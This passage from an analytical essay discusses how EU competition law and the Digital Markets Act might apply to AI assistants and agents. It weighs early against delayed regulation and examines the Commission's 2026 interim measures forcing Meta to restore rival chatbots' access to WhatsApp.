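The white paper also cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that agents may replace one type of gatekeeper with another. A provider with more consumers could use their data to make better recommendations, which would attract still more consumers, and could then charge suppliers substantial fees. Legislators wrote the DMA for very similar markets, in which platforms connect consumers with suppliers and benefit from this kind of data feedback loop. If Hagiu and Wright are right, the reason for regulating agents would be similar to the reason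 for regulating app stores, though agents may need somewhat different duties.

The white paper does not specify which companies a separate framework would bind, what those companies would have to do, or whether the rules would apply before or after harm occurred. This makes the proposal hard to compare with the alternatives. ICLE concedes that the reasoning behind the DMA supports extending it to new AI companies, since legislators passed it because they thought ordinary enforcement often came too late. ICLE hesitates mainly because early rules could discourage experiments with new products.

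### Adding a category or stretching one

Other scholars would keep the DMA and bring AI within it. ICLE divides them into two camps. Jan-Frederick Gohsl and a group led by Ayse Gizem Yasar want the Commission to soon begin a market investigation into whether the DMA's list needs new categories for AI. Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer, in *How Future-Proof Is the DMA?*, and Peter Georg Picht, in *DMA–Innovation* (2026), think the current wording can already cover AI agents, most obviously as virtual assistants.

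The second view has good support in the Act's text, which defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, in response, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Legislators were probably thinking of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, but an agent that books a flight through an airline's website also gives its user access to another service. A chatbot that only answers questions from what its model has learned doesn't provide that access, so ChatGPT would have been a doubtful case when it first appeared. It fits the definition much better now that people can shop through it.

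This reading would spare the EU a long legislative process, but it would not add duties that the Act lacks, such as fair access terms for businesses that depend on an assistant. It would also invite litigation, because a company facing designation could argue that the Commission had read the definition too broadly.

Adding a new category would be clearer but slower. After a market investigation, the Commission can adjust many of the existing duties itself, but to add a service to the list it has to propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must then pass. Gohsl proposes letting the Commission add services by delegated act, which lets it change part of a law on its own unless Parliament or the governments object. The EU's AI Act already gives it a similar power over the list of high-risk uses of AI. But the EU treaties allow delegation only for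 the non-essential parts of a law, and the list of services largely determines whom the DMA can bind, so legislators would probably have to set fairly strict criteria for new entries.

### The Commission's review

The Commission has so far chosen none of these changes. The DMA required it to review the Act by 3 May 2026. In its consultation, it asked whether the rules were adequate for AI, and many respondents raised concerns about AI. By ICLE's account, the Commission concluded that the Act was fit for purpose, had kept pace with technology and did not need amendment. *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, a post on the blog Truth on the Market, describes the Commission as both right and wrong.

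The review is better evidence about existing gatekeepers than about new ones, because it mostly analyses how existing gatekeepers use AI inside their designated services. The Commission can fairly claim from the Google decisions that the Act works in those cases. A successful order about Android does not show that the Act could deal with the hotel agent, which is a different problem. In 2024 the High-Level Group, which advises the Commission on the DMA, had acknowledged that AI might create new gatekeepers as well as strengthen existing ones.

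The Commission does not regard the DMA as sufficient by itself either. In a document accompanying the review, which ICLE quotes, its staff wrote that the Act could not solve all the competition problems that AI raises, and that competition law would have to deal with new conduct outside the Act's duties. The Commission had already turned to competition law when Meta excluded other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, even though it had designated WhatsApp under the DMA in 2023. In February 2026 it notified Meta that it might order interim measures. It may have relied on competition law partly because the DMA's duty to offer businesses fair access does not extend to messaging services.

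The Commission is also less certain about the cloud than its overall verdict suggests. It explained in June that, alongside the AWS and Azure cases, it had opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the DMA's current duties are effective against unfair practices in cloud computing. Gohsl and Yasar's group want a similar inquiry for AI services. Cloud computing has been on the DMA's list from the beginning, so listing a service evidently does not guarantee that the duties will suit it.

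## Whether regulators should act early or wait

Even with suitable rules, regulators would have to decide when to apply them to AI. In its 2026 white paper, ICLE says the challenge is "to act early, but not too early". Nearly everyone would agree with that, but people dispute whether acting too early or too late is worse. Acting too early may prevent firms from ever building something better than today's products, while acting too late may leave little competition to protect.

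### The case for waiting

Nobody yet knows what the main AI products will be. In 2023 the typical product was a chatbot that answered questions, and three years later people can shop through one. In its response to the Commission's review of the DMA, ICLE uses the economist David Teece's 1986 account of how a young industry eventually settles on a standard kind of product. ICLE thinks generative AI has not reached that stage.

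If ICLE is right, anyone who writes detailed duties now has to guess which products they will apply to. Suppose legislators had required chatbots in 2023 to rank websites on equal terms. The rule would have suited a chatbot that lists links. But a developer building an agent to choose and book one hotel would have had to work out what equal ranking meant for a single choice, and might have kept to lists to be safe. This harm is hard to detect because nobody can complain about a product that was never released. ICLE adds that firms unsure where the thresholds lie may avoid new features, or even growth, to stay outside the rules.

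Fixed duties can also conflict with other aims, such as security. ICLE reports that companies have used the DMA's duty on access to operating systems to request access to a sensitive part of Apple's iOS that runs code for web browsers. Security specialists called this a major vulnerability. The Act lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of their systems, so ICLE goes too far in concluding that legislators wrote the duty without recognising such trade-offs. But someone still has to decide which steps are necessary, and that will be harder for AI agents that can read messages and spend money.

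Regulators would also have to predict who will hold market power, and ICLE points out that they could get this wrong in two ways. If they treat all of AI as one market, they may miss a firm that dominates a small part of it. If they focus on today's most popular chatbots, they may regulate a company that is about to lose its lead. ICLE described Gemini as struggling in 2024, and its recovery since then shows how hard such predictions are. But this difficulty also counts against waiting, because regulators who wait are predicting that the market will stay open in the meantime.

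ICLE would rather apply competition law case by case. An authority can investigate what a particular company did without deciding in advance which AI products matter, and a broad standard such as the ban on abusing a dominant position can cover products that did not exist when legislators wrote it. ICLE accepts that competition law is slow but argues that the DMA has been slow too, with long proceedings and frequent competition cases alongside them.

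### Rules that remove a rival

Manne and colleagues also warned the US Justice Department that restraining large platforms could remove strong rivals to the leading AI companies. Large platforms have money, computing power and hundreds of millions of users, so they can challenge a leader faster than most startups can.

Usage figures partly support this argument. ChatGPT was already far ahead of Gemini in December 2025, and its lead would probably have been larger if regulators had stopped Google from building Gemini into Android and Search. For AI agents, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84%. Without Google, users would have two large providers instead of three.

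But the argument works only against restraints that remove a competitor, such as a ban on offering an assistant. A duty to open Android to other assistants leaves Gemini in the market and makes its rivals stronger. Bruegel's working paper on the Android measures, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), calls them well targeted and argues that they could increase incentives to innovate. Manne and colleagues could still object that a platform gains less from inventing a feature it must share with rivals, and so may invest less. Lower investment would do harm, but probably less than losing the competitor altogether.

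### The case for acting early

Competition is hard to restore once a market has tipped to one firm. By then rivals have closed or moved to other businesses, and users have settled on that firm's product, which has improved with their data. A fine does not undo this and can take years to impose, as in the Google Shopping case.

Teresa Ribera, who oversees EU competition policy, argued for early action in AI markets in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She said that slow action in some past cases might have left dominant firms "so entrenched that markets were no longer contestable". She called the present a critical time because AI markets are developing very fast and assistants may become an important way for people to reach AI services.

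She is right to say "might", since nobody can know whether earlier action would have kept web search open. Markets that tipped are also easier to remember than leaders that fell, such as MySpace, which lost its lead in social networking without regulatory intervention. Still, acting too late is likely to do more lasting harm than acting too early. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, although they seldom do so quickly, whereas a company that has closed for lack of users is unlikely to come back.

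### A test of when to act

The white paper contains arguments for acting early and for waiting. ICLE concedes that the DMA's logic favours extending the Act to new AI firms, and writes that EU policymakers must consider making it the main law on competition in AI unless they are willing to abandon that logic. It then warns against acting prematurely, but in the conclusion it grants that new gatekeepers may "harden" their positions if policymakers wait too long.

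These statements are consistent, since both mistakes are possible and harmful. But ICLE does not explain how to weigh one mistake against the other, or what evidence should persuade the Commission to stop waiting. It writes only "Time will tell" about whether new gatekeepers will appear soon.

The closest thing to a test for when regulators should act is the DMA's provision for designating companies that are expected to become entrenched soon. ICLE mentions this provision but does not propose it as a trigger. It applies only to the services listed in the Act, and it requires the kind of forecast that ICLE distrusts.

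ICLE's argument also implies that regulators should wait until products and market structure have settled. But a market can settle because one firm has won. In Teece's theory, once an industry has a standard product, firms compete less on design and more on price, and assets such as distribution become more important. The companies that control phones and messaging apps would then be strongest just when the market looked stable enough to regulate.

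A better test would compare the expected costs of the two mistakes. The rule below is only an illustration. It does not come from ICLE or the Commission, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the market will tip if regulators do nothing, L the cost of acting too late, and R the cost of regulating a market that would have stayed open anyway. Regulators should act early if

p × L > (1 − p) × R

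Suppose acting too late does 100 units of harm and needless regulation does 20. If the market has a 20% chance of tipping, the expected harm is 20 from waiting and 16 from acting, so regulators should act. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 10 from waiting and 18 from acting, so they should wait. The two are equal when the chance is one in six. If needless regulation also did 100 units of harm, regulators should act only if the chance of tipping exceeded 50%. People who agree on how likely tipping is can therefore disagree about whether to act because they estimate these harms differently.

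The rule leaves out what regulators learn by waiting. Suppose that in the 20% case they could see within a year whether the market was tipping. If a year's delay did 10 of damage in a tipping market, the expected harm from waiting would be 2, compared with 16 from acting at once. If it did 90, the expected harm from waiting would be 18, and they should act now. ICLE's case for patience is therefore strongest where tipping is gradual and easy to detect.

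The rule also rests on the assumption that early action always works. If early action prevented tipping only half the time, its expected benefit in the 20% case would fall from 20 to 10, and waiting would be better. ICLE's doubts about whether the DMA's duties suit AI agents are relevant because poorly suited duties would impose costs without doing much to keep the market open.

A temporary measure strengthens the case for acting early, because regulators can drop it if they turn out to be wrong. If that reduced the harm from needless intervention from 20 to 5, even a 10% chance of tipping would justify action, since the expected harm would be 10 from waiting and 4.5 from acting. EU competition law allows temporary measures, and the Commission has used them in a case about AI assistants.

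### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta pre-installed its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation that July, suspecting that Meta was using a dominant position in messaging to impose the assistant on its users.

On 15 October Meta went further and introduced terms that barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface through which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp. The terms were due to take full effect on 15 January 2026. The Italian authority widened its case in November and, in late December, ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), they risked "serious and irreparable harm to competition".

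According to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the authority reasoned that Meta AI, as the only chatbot inside WhatsApp, would have been the only one able to learn from users' conversations there. It could have become more personal and harder to match, and users would have had less and less reason to switch. The authority gave the example of Luzia, a Spanish assistant that had built its business through WhatsApp.

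The Italian order applied only to Italy. The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025, but the ban took effect in January and lasted until 4 March, when Meta readmitted rivals for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee appeared to have the same practical effect as the ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that had applied before 15 October. This order will last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

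Italy had dropped its case the day before. Armellini (2026) reported in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* that the regulator did so because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy. The closure therefore did not clear Meta.

To impose interim measures, the Commission needs to show only that a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. In this case, it provisionally found that WhatsApp had been dominant among consumer communication apps since at least January 2023.

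*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that the order was "regulatory overreach" and gave OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product for which European businesses pay. This resembles Manne and colleagues' argument. Meta is dominant in messaging but a challenger in AI assistants, and the order gives the market leader free use of the challenger's best route to customers. But ChatGPT probably depends less on WhatsApp than most assistants, because so many people already use ChatGPT directly. A small company like Luzia has much more to lose from a ban. The order also leaves Meta free to offer its own assistant in WhatsApp.

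Meta has a better case on price. Chan notes that Ribera called the fee too high for competitors to sustain but that she gave no details. A lower fee might be fair, since assistants send their messages through a system that Meta built and maintains. If the Commission eventually finds no abuse, Meta may have served its rivals for free for up to three years, the kind of cost R stands for in the rule above. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

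Colangelo does not appear to have published a view on the case. ICLE's white paper, which predates the June order, cites the Italian and EU proceedings only in a footnote, alongside a Brazilian decision that suspended the same terms.

### Whether competition law acted in time

The Commission's order came just under eight months after Meta announced its new terms. That is much faster than the Google Shopping case. It also compares well with the DMA, under which Google's deadline to comply falls about seventeen months after the Android proceedings began. The WhatsApp case therefore supports ICLE's view that competition law can adapt to AI, and shows that ex ante rules are not always quicker.

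The order still came almost five months after the ban took effect. During that time, rivals had either no access outside Italy or access at a price the Commission thought they could not afford. The Italian authority acted sooner, about ten weeks after Meta introduced the terms and before they applied in full.

Both authorities had an unusually simple remedy, which was to order Meta to return to the terms under which it had previously let other assistants use WhatsApp. Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything new. Interim measures are much better at preserving access than at creating it, and Google's rivals had never had equal access to Android's features that an order could restore.

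The Commission also uses them very rarely. This was only its second such order under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The EU's General Court suspended an earlier order in the IMS Health case of 2001, and the law firm Houthoff suggests in *A rare show of force* that this helped deter the Commission from using them for nearly two decades. Meta appealed to the same court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Another law firm, Steptoe, thinks Meta may deny that the matter was urgent or that the market risked tipping. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Ribera has promised to use the power again in similar circumstances, but a defeat could make that difficult.

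Progress on the original complaint has been much slower. Italy began by investigating the pre-installation of Meta AI, and more than sixteen months later no EU authority appears to have decided whether the practice was lawful. The Commission's June announcement is about access for rival assistants and leaves it unclear whether the continuing investigation also covers pre-installation.

The case also depended on WhatsApp's apparent dominance. The EU's ban on abuse applies only to dominant firms, so authorities could use it against an established platform extending its power into AI, but not against a fast-growing new assistant that was not yet dominant in any market. If such an assistant became the main way to book hotels, competition law would restrain how it treated hotels only once it was dominant, and by then the market might already have tipped.
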